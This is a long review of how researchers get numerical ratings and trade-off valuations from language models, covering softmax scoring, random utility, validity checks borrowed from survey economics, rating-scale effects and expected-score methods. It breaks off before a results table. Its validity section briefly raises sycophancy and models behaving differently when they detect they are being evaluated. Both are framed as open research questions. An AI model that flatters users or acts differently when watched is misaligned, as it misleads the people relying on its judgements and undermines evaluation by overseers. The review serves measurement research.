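# Reliability of numerical ratings and trade-off judgements elicited from language models

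## What a number from a language model is, and how it can be judged without a right answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which words are likely to follow and writes them out piece by piece, and it produces numbers in the same way. Some of these numbers can be checked against a known answer, such as the sum of a column of figures or the boiling point of ethanol. But many questions have no known correct answer, such as how toxic a comment is on a scale from 1 to 5, how much a cleaner river is worth to a household, or how many units of one good would make up for losing a unit of another. The usual measure of a model, the share of answers it gets right, can't be applied to these questions. Researchers who study these numbers have therefore borrowed from psychometrics, which is the theory of psychological tests, and from the part of economics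 that values things not sold in markets. Both fields have long experience of measuring things without known correct answers.

### From scores to a number

The units in which a model reads and writes are tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, the model takes in the text so far and computes one raw score for every token on the list. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and they have no fixed total, so a second step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

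pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model itself that makes the probabilities more or less even.

Suppose a model has to rate a comment from 1 to 5, and only the tokens "3", "4" and "5" have scores (logits) high enough to matter, at 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. At T = 1 the exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 1.649, which add up to 11.756. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the logits first divided by 0.5 and by 2.

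| Rating | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.231 | 0.114 | 0.292 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.227 |

The model still has to output one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "4". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 about 63 runs in 100 give a 4, 23 give a 3 and 14 give a 5. A user who asks once and gets a "4" has seen one draw from this distribution and can't tell how spread out it is. Setting the temperature to zero gives a 4 on every run but doesn't change the underlying scores, and a small change in wording that shifts those scores can still change the answer to 3.

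Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit cancels out of the formula. The gap of 1.0 between "4" and "3" means that 4 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as 3. If there are only two possible answers and one has probability p, the gap divided by the temperature equals that answer's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Real requests are more complicated than the example. The model computes the scores for each new token from all the text so far, including what it has already written, so if it reasons before giving a figure, the probabilities for that figure depend on the reasoning it sampled. An amount such as 1,650 may also take several tokens. Fixing the temperature does not remove all variation. Hydari and Iqbal list the other requests in the same batch, low-level numerical routines and unannounced changes of model version among the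 factors that can shift the probabilities before sampling.

### Ways of asking

The elicitation format, the way someone asks for a number, determines what they can learn from the answer. The table shows five formats applied to the same river clean-up, with invented answers.

| Elicitation format | Question | Answer | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How valuable is the clean-up, from 1 to 10? | 7 | A position on a scale with no unit |
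| Open-ended amount | What is the most this household should pay per year? | $400 | A value in dollars |
| Yes/no vote at a price | Should it vote for the clean-up at $200 a year? | Yes | A lower bound: at least $200 |
| Choice between options | The clean-up at $200, or a new bus line at $150? | The clean-up | An ordering of two packages |
| Allocation | Divide $1,000 among the clean-up, the bus line and other spending. | 300 / 200 / 500 | Shares of a fixed budget |

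Research on models as judges of text uses other names for the same distinctions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, one item at a time, from pairwise and listwise judging. The output may be a score, a label or a ranking.

Each of these formats can affect the answers, at least with people. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, reviewed decades of surveys on what people would pay for public goods such as clean water. Open-ended questions drew many zeros and many unrealistically high sums. When interviewers raised or lowered a bid step by step, later answers could stay close to the opening figure. When respondents picked from a printed card of amounts, the range on the card could affect their choice. Rankings did not necessarily show whether anyone would pay at all. Johnston and colleagues preferred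 a single yes/no vote, though these answers too can be biased toward the price offered or respond too little to it.

### What a choice implies about value

A rating or an amount is already a number. A vote or a choice is not, and getting from choices to values takes a theory of how values lead to choices. The standard theory is the random utility model. Each option i has a fixed score Vᵢ, its utility, and a random term εᵢ that changes from one occasion to the next:

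Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

The chooser takes the option with the highest total, so an option with a lower fixed score sometimes wins because of the noise. This happens more often when the fixed scores are closer.

How much more often depends on the shape of the noise. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, assumes that the random terms are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution. In its simplest form, the standard Gumbel, the probability that a term falls below a value ε is exp(−e^(−ε)). Option i beats option j when εⱼ is smaller than Vᵢ − Vⱼ + εᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals, and then averaging over the possible values of εᵢ, leads to an integral with a simple answer:

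P(i) = ∫ e^(−ε) exp(−S e^(−ε)) dε = 1 / S, where S = Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

The sum covers every option, i included. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(Vᵢ) gives the logit choice rule:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring option wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. Researchers mostly use the rule in reverse, to estimate the gap in utility from a model's choices. If a model picks A over B in 88 runs out of 100, the estimated gap is the log-odds, ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2.

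The rule is the softmax formula with utilities in place of logits. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists its independent origins, including Luce's 1959 choice axiom and McFadden's 1974 derivation from random utility. The shared form explains why "logit" has two meanings. In machine learning it is a raw score before the softmax, while in the study of choice it is the name of the rule that yields the probabilities.

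In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) have a model answer with a single token, the label A or B. Its choice then exactly follows a random utility model in which the logit of each label is the fixed score and the temperature multiplies the noise. A researcher can read these scores directly if the model's internals are open to inspection, whereas an economist has to estimate a person's scores from many choices. Scores for closed models can still be estimated from choices, as Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* by fitting the logit rule to a model's recorded choices. They assumed one set of utilities throughout, whereas studies of human populations often use a mixed logit, which lets tastes differ from person to person.

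Any list of scores that goes through a softmax has the random utility form, even if the model favours label A merely because A comes first, so the form alone does not show that the scores reflect preferences. Buchanan and Foster treat "these logits are utilities" as a claim to test, and in their tests an option's place in the menu could change its score. A gap of 2 between scores can come from a strong preference or from weak noise, so its size is not a direct measure of how strong the preference is. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* cites the econometrician Wilcox's warning that noise levels are not comparable between contexts unless the researcher first puts the utilities on a common scale.

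### The role the model is playing

Whether an odd answer is a fault depends on the role in which the model gives it. Suppose a model gives $300 a year as the value of cleaning ten lakes, and $400 a year as the value of cleaning only five of those lakes.

If a model is advising a household, two answers that would have the household pay more for strictly less are a mistake. A person who gave the same two answers on their own behalf might have limited attention or just odd tastes, and a survey would record the answers as given. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, chose the advisory role for this reason when they gave a published survey on water quality to six models.

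A model that stands in for such a person must be judged differently, by whether people of that kind really answer as it does. Coherence that one would want from an adviser can therefore be a defect in a stand-in. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as synthetic survey respondents, lists over-coherence among their failures, along with too narrow a range of answers. On the audit's score, the best model reached 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a purely statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for the real answers of the same people.

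A model acting as a judge gives marks to text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes judges that evaluate other models' output from judges that annotate text from other sources. A judge makes the equivalent of the lake error when it gives an essay a lower mark after someone has corrected a mistake in it. Some errors matter less in judging than in advice. If a judge's marks are all one point too high, it still ranks the essays correctly, but an adviser does harm with every answer if its dollar amounts are all double what they should be.

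A model's answers are hardest to assess when it reports on itself, as when a researcher gives it a personality questionnaire or asks how strongly it wants something. If the answers are inconsistent, the model may be reporting a real state poorly, or it may have no stable state to report. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers can reasonably assume that anxiety exists in people but cannot assume that it exists in a statistical model, so translating a questionnaire written for people is not enough to make it suitable for a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that the questionnaire items may have been in the training data, in which case the model may be recognising a familiar test.

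### Judging answers without a key

Ratings are reliable if the same question gets the same answer when it is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning, and valid if they measure what people take them to measure. They can be perfectly reliable without being valid, as when a model replies "7" to everything.

Economists had to work out how to check the validity of an estimate without knowing the true value. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and released over 250,000 barrels of crude oil. *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012) describes how the spill set off a debate about compensation and about whether any method could value a natural environment that few people use directly. The contested method was the stated-preference survey, which infers values from what people say they would pay or choose. Johnston and colleagues quote an early sceptic, Scott,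 who wrote in 1965: "ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response". Over the following decades, economists responded by developing a set of separate checks. Alexander and Kling propose using these checks on language models generally, both for questions about money and for other questions.

*Content validity* concerns the question itself. A survey should describe the good, the payment and the decision clearly and credibly. A model may also recall a published survey and its results instead of answering afresh. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of their water-quality scale to make this less likely, but they concede that recall is still possible.

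*Theoretical validity* is whether answers move as theory predicts. Fewer people should vote for a policy as its price rises, and people should never value the whole of a good below one of its parts, which is the scope test that the answers about the ten lakes failed. A model's answers should likewise respond in the right direction to what should matter and ignore what should not. Alexander and Kling hold that this check applies to models unchanged and provides most of the evidence of validity, since it needs predictions but no true answer. The check is only as good as those predictions. Economics supplies firm ones for prices. For toxicity or harm, Alexander and Kling would fall back on the theory of the field, accepted practice or common sense, and when such a prediction fails, the fault may lie as easily in the prediction as in the model. Survey economists have the same problem. Johnston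 and colleagues note that values may legitimately fail to rise with quantity, and that stricter tests make assumptions about preferences that the basic axioms of choice do not require.

*Convergent validity* is whether different ways of measuring the same value agree. Researchers can compare a model's answers across prompts, elicitation formats or scoring methods, or against human estimates. (Economists group convergent and theoretical validity together as construct validity.) Agreement is stronger evidence when the two measures have little in common. Alexander and Kling call their own comparison a weak test because it applies two formulas to the same set of votes.

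*Reliability* is easier to check in a model than in a person, who remembers the first interview and soon tires of the questions. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times with no memory carried over. But a provider can update a model without changing its name, so results need to hold across versions as well as across samples.

The remaining concepts assume that the respondent has something to lose. *Criterion validity* compares stated values with a measure closer to the truth, typically real payments. Johnston and colleagues describe an early example from 1979, in which Bishop and Heberlein offered hunters real cash for goose-hunting permits. The prices hunters said they would accept were about 60% higher than those they did accept. A model never pays or gives anything up, so no such comparison exists for it. The nearest substitute is to check whether a model's stated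 values match its actions, for instance when it spends a user's budget.

*Incentive compatibility* means that a respondent does best by answering truthfully. Johnston and colleagues prefer the single yes/no vote largely because it has this property for public goods, provided the payment is binding and the respondent thinks the vote counts. A model doesn't pay, so this argument gives no reason to expect its yes/no votes to be especially honest. The format may even be a disadvantage, because, as Alexander and Kling point out, a leaning toward "yes" could by itself produce approval at nearly every price. Instead of incentive compatibility, they consider whether the set-up rewards telling users what they want to hear, a tendency known in AI research as sycophancy.

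*Consequentiality* is the respondent's belief that their answer may influence the decision and that they will have to pay if the policy goes ahead. The counterpart for a model is whether it behaves differently when the stakes appear real, which overlaps with existing work on whether models can tell that they are being evaluated. Alexander and Kling did not test these last two counterparts and regard them as open empirical questions, whereas a survey designer can partly build the human versions into the questionnaire.

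Passing every check of theoretical validity would show only that a model's answers are coherent. Suppose a model follows a crude rule that a household would pay 2% of its income for the larger of two river clean-ups and 1% for the smaller, and half as much if the river is far away. For a household on $75,000, this gives $1,500 and $750 for a nearby river, and $750 and $375 for a distant one. The amounts rise with income and the size of the clean-up and fall with distance, and votes based on them change from yes to no as the price rises. All of this would still be true if every amount were ten times larger, because the tests check only the direction of each effect. Alexander and Kling acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish such a rule from a genuine weighing of the case, and that a model trained on the economics literature may have learned which answers pass them. They consider theoretical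 validity necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgement. A comparison with human estimates could expose the tenfold error, but it would not identify the right figure within the plausible range, because the human estimates are uncertain too.

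## Choosing the rating scale

Most people who ask a model for a rating choose 1 to 5, 0 to 10, or 0 to 100 out of habit. Apart from wording, such as verbal labels or the order in which a rubric lists its points, designing a numerical scale means choosing its format, its range, and whether it includes negative values. The format is ordinal if the model must answer in whole numbers and continuous if it may use decimals. The range is the number of whole-number points the scale covers, so 1 to 5 has five points and 0 to 10 has eleven. A scale that includes negative values, like −5 to +5, is signed, and one that doesn't is unsigned.

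Survey researchers have studied all three choices in people and found no format or range that is clearly best. According to the literature summary in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), continuous scales preserve more information than discrete ones, but neither format is consistently more reliable, and adding points to the scale helps in some studies and hurts in others. The usual recommendation for questionnaires is seven points, give or take two, according to *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991).

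Including negative numbers on a rating scale can substantially change the ratings people give. Schwarz and colleagues report a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Half saw the points numbered from 0 to 10, and the other half saw them numbered from −5 to +5. On the unsigned scale, 34% chose a point between 0 and 5, but only 13% chose the equivalent points, −5 to 0, on the signed scale. People probably read 0 as the absence of success and −5 as outright failure. In a follow-up, students read about a man who had rated his satisfaction with his health one step above the bottom of the scale. They guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if his rating was −4 on the signed scale, and 1.0 times if it was 1 on the 0 to 10 scale.

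Negative numbers on a rating scale can push answers down as well as up. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, asked over 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain how negative or positive the impact of climate change would be. On the scale with negative numbers, 82% chose a point below the middle, compared with 71% on the scale without them. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the question, so a fixed correction from one scale to the other would not work.

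### Putting scores on a common scale

To compare ratings from different scales, researchers normalise them, which means converting each one to its position between the ends of its scale:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the raw score, and a and b are the lowest and highest values on the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. A 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.60. If a researcher then sorts texts into low, middle and high thirds, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67, the 4 counts as high and the 6 as middle.

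The model may still have judged the text the same way both times. Suppose its underlying judgement was 0.64. The nearest point on the five-point scale is 4, and the nearest on the eleven-point scale is 6. The formula cannot undo this rounding. It also depends on the lowest number standing for the lowest amount of the quality, and models do not always use scales that way.

### How far a change of scale moves the scores

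Jo and colleagues ran the most direct test of these choices. They combined two formats, four ranges (3, 5, 11 and 21 points) and two signs into 16 scales. Five models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) rated the same texts on every scale. They rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. One version of the prompt asked only for a score, and the other added a rubric that broke the quality being rated into parts, such as insults and threats for toxicity.

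The analysis compares only minimal pairs, meaning two scales that differ in a single choice. There are 40 of these: 8 differ in format, 24 in range and 8 in sign. For each pair of scales s and t, Jo and colleagues calculated two measures over the N texts:

Numerical sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢ,ₛ − zᵢ,ₜ|

Semantic sensitivity = the share of texts whose score falls in a different third on s than on t

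When a 0-to-1 scale is divided into thirds, the size of a change doesn't determine whether it crosses a boundary. For example, a move from 0.30 to 0.36 crosses from the bottom third into the middle third, but the much larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 stays within the top third.

| What changes | Average shift in normalised score | Texts that change category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
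| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A single change to the scale moved scores by about a tenth of its length and put about one text in five into a different category. The effect of changing the range or sign also depended on whether the scale was ordinal or continuous. Changing the range moved scores by 0.128 on ordinal scales and by 0.068 on continuous ones. Changing the sign had more effect on continuous scales, where 24.4% of texts changed category, compared with 16.3% on ordinal scales.

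These averages hide large differences between the tasks. Depending on which choice changed, 8% to 10% of film reviews, 13% to 15% of news sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity switched category. A negative number has an obvious meaning for sentiment and political leaning, which run between two opposite poles, but not for toxicity, which runs from none to a lot. The models put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of continuous unsigned scales, and 47% to 52% in the top third of continuous signed scales. Jo and colleagues infer that the models tended to treat 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale went down to −5 or −10, although the prompt told them to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. A mildly toxic comment might then get a 2 on either eleven-point scale, which normalises to 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 10 and to 0.70 on the scale from −5 to +5. Toxicity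 was the only quality in the study without two opposite poles, so other differences between the tasks could also contribute.

The rubric made almost no difference, changing both sensitivity measures by at most 0.007. If unclear definitions of toxicity or sentiment had caused the instability, explicit criteria should have reduced it, so it more likely arises when a model converts its judgement into a number. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest helped only slightly, reducing the average shift by 0.006 to 0.016 in the three open models.

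Jo and colleagues also worked out which factors explain the differences among their 1,200 estimates of each measure, with one estimate for each combination of minimal pair, task, prompt and model.

| Factor | Share of variation in numerical sensitivity | Share of variation in semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Which scales are compared | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Combination of scales and task | 15.8% | 16.0% |
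| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompt (with or without rubric) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Remaining combinations | 11.6% | 14.9% |

How far scores move depends mostly on the scales, while the risk of a changed category depends mostly on what the model is rating. Differences between models account for only a small share of the variation, so these five were about equally sensitive, but other models may not be. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models by switching from a 0 to 5 scale to an unusual one from 0.74 to 1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than a tenth of the scale was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small, older Llama-3.1-8B.

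### How much is rounding or chance

Some of the movement that Jo and colleagues measured is unavoidable, because a scale with few points forces a model to round. The following estimate of the rounding effect is not from their study. A scale with k points has gaps of 1/(k − 1) after normalisation. If scores are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest point moves them by a quarter of a gap on average, or 1/(4(k − 1)). Rounding also moves some scores across a boundary between thirds. The table compares these calculated values with the measured effect of switching between a continuous and an ordinal scale.

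| Scale | Shift from rounding (calculated) | Shift measured | Category changes from rounding (calculated) | Category changes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.125 | 0.146 | 16.7% | 18% to 20% |
| 21 points | 0.0125 | 0.078 | 1.7% | 18% to 20% |

The calculated figures are only a guide, because real scores are not evenly spread. Still, rounding could explain most of the format effect on the 3-point scale and very little of it on the 21-point scale. Wording may explain part of the remainder, since the longer ordinal scales had labels for intermediate levels, such as "slightly" and "strongly", and the continuous scales did not.

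Chance may also explain some of the difference between scales, because sampling makes ratings vary from run to run. Measuring this variation would require running one scale twice, and Jo and colleagues report no repeat runs. They sampled the three open models at a temperature of 1.0. Their confidence intervals are very narrow, but do not include this variation because they come from resampling the texts, not the models' answers.

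Other studies disagree about the size of re-run noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended chat questions, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times at a temperature of 0.3, and the average correlation between the rankings from any two runs was only 0.363. By contrast, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found that nine of twelve judges were reliable enough with a single score, and that the cheaper models were almost perfectly repeatable at temperature 0.

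The results of Jo and colleagues put a rough upper limit on re-run noise. Scores moved by 0.068 when only the range of a continuous scale changed. That figure already includes re-run noise, so the noise on continuous scales is unlikely to be much larger on average. But noise of 0.068 could still account for most of the 0.078 effect on the 21-point scale. Without a repeat run, nobody can tell how much of that effect comes from the scale.

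Chance cannot explain the toxicity result, however. The share of comments in the top third more than doubles whenever the scale has negative numbers, whereas random variation would move some scores up and others down. Kim and colleagues found further evidence of a real effect when they compared twelve other scales with a 0 to 5 scale, using GPT-5-mini as the judge at temperature 0. They found that 14.2% of scores moved by more than a tenth of the scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the average normalised score fell from 97.4 out of 100 on the 0 to 5 scale to 89.9 on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale. An average over 500 answers should hardly change if the scores vary only by chance.

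By contrast, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used only scales without negative numbers in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Six models rated the same material from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed. Li and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls when they differ in order or level. It averaged 0.949 across the three scales for toxicity, among the highest of the six tasks, and 0.740 for open-ended chat answers. The high figure for toxicity fits the idea that negative numbers cause much of the trouble with toxicity ratings. It is not proof, because the texts differed and an intraclass correlation comes out high when a set contains both very mild and very toxic texts.

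### Numbers that models prefer

A model's judgement can change with the rating scale, partly because models give some numbers more often than others. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for scores between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. The 7.0 probably stood for a top mark or close to it, but it normalises to only 0.80. As a result, 81.5% of scores on this scale differed by more than a tenth from those on a 0 to 100 scale. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 distorted scores far less, because the round number 2.0 is close to the top of that range.

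A long scale doesn't guarantee fine distinctions. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes heaping, in which scores pile up on a few values. On a 0 to 100 scale, these are often multiples of 5 or 10, which may reflect the training data. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores on the essays that several examiners also marked were 3.5 or 7.5, even though its written justifications were coherent.

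Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that three models gave too few 0s and 5s, and too many 1s and 4s, on a clinical scale from 0 to 5. When scores are normalised, a rating one point below the maximum becomes 0.80 on this scale but 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 10. In tests by Kim and colleagues, however, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum rating on a 0 to 5 scale 78.9% of the time.

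### Which scale to use

For qualities that vary only in amount, such as toxicity, harm or severity, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers whose lowest point means the quality is absent. Schwarz and colleagues gave the same advice for questionnaires in 1991, and recommended negative numbers for qualities with two opposite poles, such as political positions.

Using round limits and telling the model what they mean also helps. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one, the share of shifted scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2% for mathematics problems. For Arena-Hard, where no answer is simply correct, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

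The evidence on scale length is weaker. Li and colleagues compared the models' average ratings with those of twelve people on 150 items, and the intraclass correlation was 0.853 for the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. These gaps are small, and 0 to 10 ranked first for chat answers. Jo and colleagues found that 3-point ordinal scales agreed best with the human labels for political leaning and worst for sentiment. A scale from 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, but these results don't show that it is best for a new task.

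The choice of scale matters less when a researcher only wants to rank systems. Kim and colleagues scored the output of eight models on six scales, and their order never changed, even where average scores fell by almost 10 points. The scale matters a great deal for any rule with a cut-off, such as removing every comment that scores above 0.67, and for comparing averages from studies that used different scales.

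Since no scale is safe in general, Jo and colleagues advise checking whether the main findings hold on at least one other scale. This check is more informative if the researcher also repeats the original scale. Suppose scores differ by 0.03 between two runs on a 0 to 5 scale and by 0.10 between that scale and a 0 to 10 scale. Most of the second difference then comes from the change of scale, including its rounding. If both differences are 0.10, the model's answers are too noisy to show whether the scale matters, and the researcher needs to reduce the noise first.

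## Extracting the number: one answer, an average, token probabilities or a mapped text

After choosing a question and a scale, a researcher has to decide how to turn the model's output into a score. The simplest way is to take the number the model writes, but this can hide differences between texts. The table lists the main options.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
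| One written number | Text output | One short answer | Hides how close the other scores came |
| Mean of repeated draws | Text output, temperature above zero | One answer per draw | Random error, which shrinks slowly as draws accumulate |
| Expected score from token probabilities | Token probabilities | One token | Awkward for numbers of several tokens, misleading after reasoning |
| Written answer matched to a scale | Text output and an embedding model | One short text and a cheap second step | Depends on the wording of the reference statements |

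### What the most likely score leaves out

Suppose a model rates two essays from 1 to 5. For one essay, the score 4 has a probability of 0.6 and 5 has 0.4. For the other, 4 has 0.6 and 3 has 0.4. The most likely score, or mode, is 4 both times, so greedy decoding produces a tie. The expected score weights each point on the scale by its probability:

E = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

This gives 4.4 for one essay and 3.6 for the other. The division matters because tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence, can have probability too. If "4" has 0.5, "5" has 0.3 and other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the sum without the division is 3.5, which is lower than either likely score. Dividing by 0.8 gives 4.38.

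The mean of repeated draws at a temperature of 1 approaches the same value without access to probabilities. For the 4.4 essay, the mean of ten draws has a standard error of about 0.15, and detecting smaller differences requires more draws. Repeating the question at temperature zero is useless because every answer is a 4. Temperature also affects the expected score, which falls from 4.4 to 4.31 if the researcher calculates the probabilities at 0.5 instead of 1.

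*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode with the expected score on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models. A judge earned one point for picking the right answer and half a point for a tie. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and task. When the judges rated answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without reasoning, using the expected score instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench (2,985 pairs) from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

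Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and a tie always counts as 50%. On those pairs, the expected scores reached 72%. An extra 22 points on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points overall, close to the measured gain of 4.0. A longer scale did not prevent ties. When GPT-4o rated from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, perhaps because models use only a few round values on long scales.

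The expected score discards information too. A text that the model would certainly rate 3 and a text that it would rate 1 or 5 with equal probability both get 3.0. Recording the standard deviation as well distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first text and 2 for the second.

### Numbers that take several tokens

The expected score is easy to calculate when every score is a single token. Some models have one token for each whole number up to 999, but others write numbers digit by digit, and decimals and large dollar amounts often take several tokens. When a number takes several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

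Suppose a model rates a text from 0 to 100 and writes the number one digit at a time. The first digit is "8" with probability 0.6 and "7" with probability 0.4. After "8", the next digit is "0" with probability 0.55 and "5" with probability 0.45. After "7", it is always "5".

| Number | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 85 | 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.27 |

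The expected score is 79.35. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it outputs 80, even though 75 is the most probable number.

Providers that report token probabilities typically report them only at each step of the answer the model wrote. If that answer was 80, the researcher can see that "7" had a probability of 0.4 as the first digit, but not which digit would have followed it. With an open model, the researcher can supply each possible first digit and read off the probabilities of the next one, though this takes extra runs. For dollar amounts, averaging repeated draws is much simpler.

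### Reasoning before the number

If a model reasons before it gives a score, the token probabilities show only how likely each score is after that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning leads firmly to a 4 in 60% of runs and to a 5 in the other 40%. The average over many runs is 4.4, but in any single run nearly all the probability is on one score, so the final token's probabilities don't show the uncertainty about which reasoning the model will produce.

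When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation before the score, the average standard deviation of its scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. Explaining first also made the judge models less accurate in 30 of the 40 cases that used expected scores to rate answers, singly or in pairs. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o.

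Reasoning did help some small models choose the better of two answers without scoring them. On MT-Bench, another set of answers with human preferences, Prometheus-2-7B reached 75.4% when it explained first and 33.4% when it did not. The study used one prompt for each setting and one piece of reasoning for each item, and tested no model trained to reason at length. Its results are therefore weak evidence about current models that always reason before answering.

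For such models, a researcher can repeat the run several times, with fresh reasoning each time, and average the scores. Repeating the run shows variation that can't be seen in a single run, but averaging doesn't correct any shift in the answers caused by reasoning, which might occur with open-ended dollar amounts.

A model can also give its number first and explain it afterwards, so the explanation can't influence the number. But the explanation is based on the number the model happened to write, so it provides little information about other scores the model was almost as likely to give.

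### TrustJudge and contradictory judgements

Coarse scores and ties can also make a judge's answers contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two kinds of contradiction:

- *Score-comparison inconsistency* means that separate scores and a direct comparison disagree. For example, a judge may give one answer a 4 and another a 3, but choose the lower-rated answer when it sees both together. Equal scores also count as inconsistent if the comparison has a winner, and so do unequal scores if the comparison is a tie.
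- *Pairwise transitivity inconsistency* means that comparisons among three answers don't fit together. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Or it may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C.

TrustJudge uses expected scores to reduce the disagreement between scores and comparisons. The judge rates each answer on a longer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5, and the researcher converts the expected score back to the original scale. An expected score of 80 should become 1 + (80 − 1) × 4/99 = 4.19. The formula in the paper omits the starting point of the scale and gives 80 × 4/99 = 3.23. It also applies the exponential function to probabilities, although the accompanying text refers to logits. On a 100-point scale, this would push every score close to the middle. Anyone who reuses the method should apply the ordinary expected-score formula or check the published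 code.

For comparisons, the judge model compares each pair in both orders. Under the usual rule, differing verdicts count as a tie. TrustJudge instead adds each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose A wins with probability 0.90 and B with 0.05 when A comes first, and A wins with 0.40 and B with 0.55 when B comes first. The verdicts differ, so the usual rule gives a tie. TrustJudge picks A, because the totals are 1.30 for A and 0.60 for B.

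Wang, Song and colleagues tested the method on answers to 580 questions. The middle columns of the table show how often scores disagreed with comparisons, and the last two columns show how many sets of five answers contained a transitivity contradiction.

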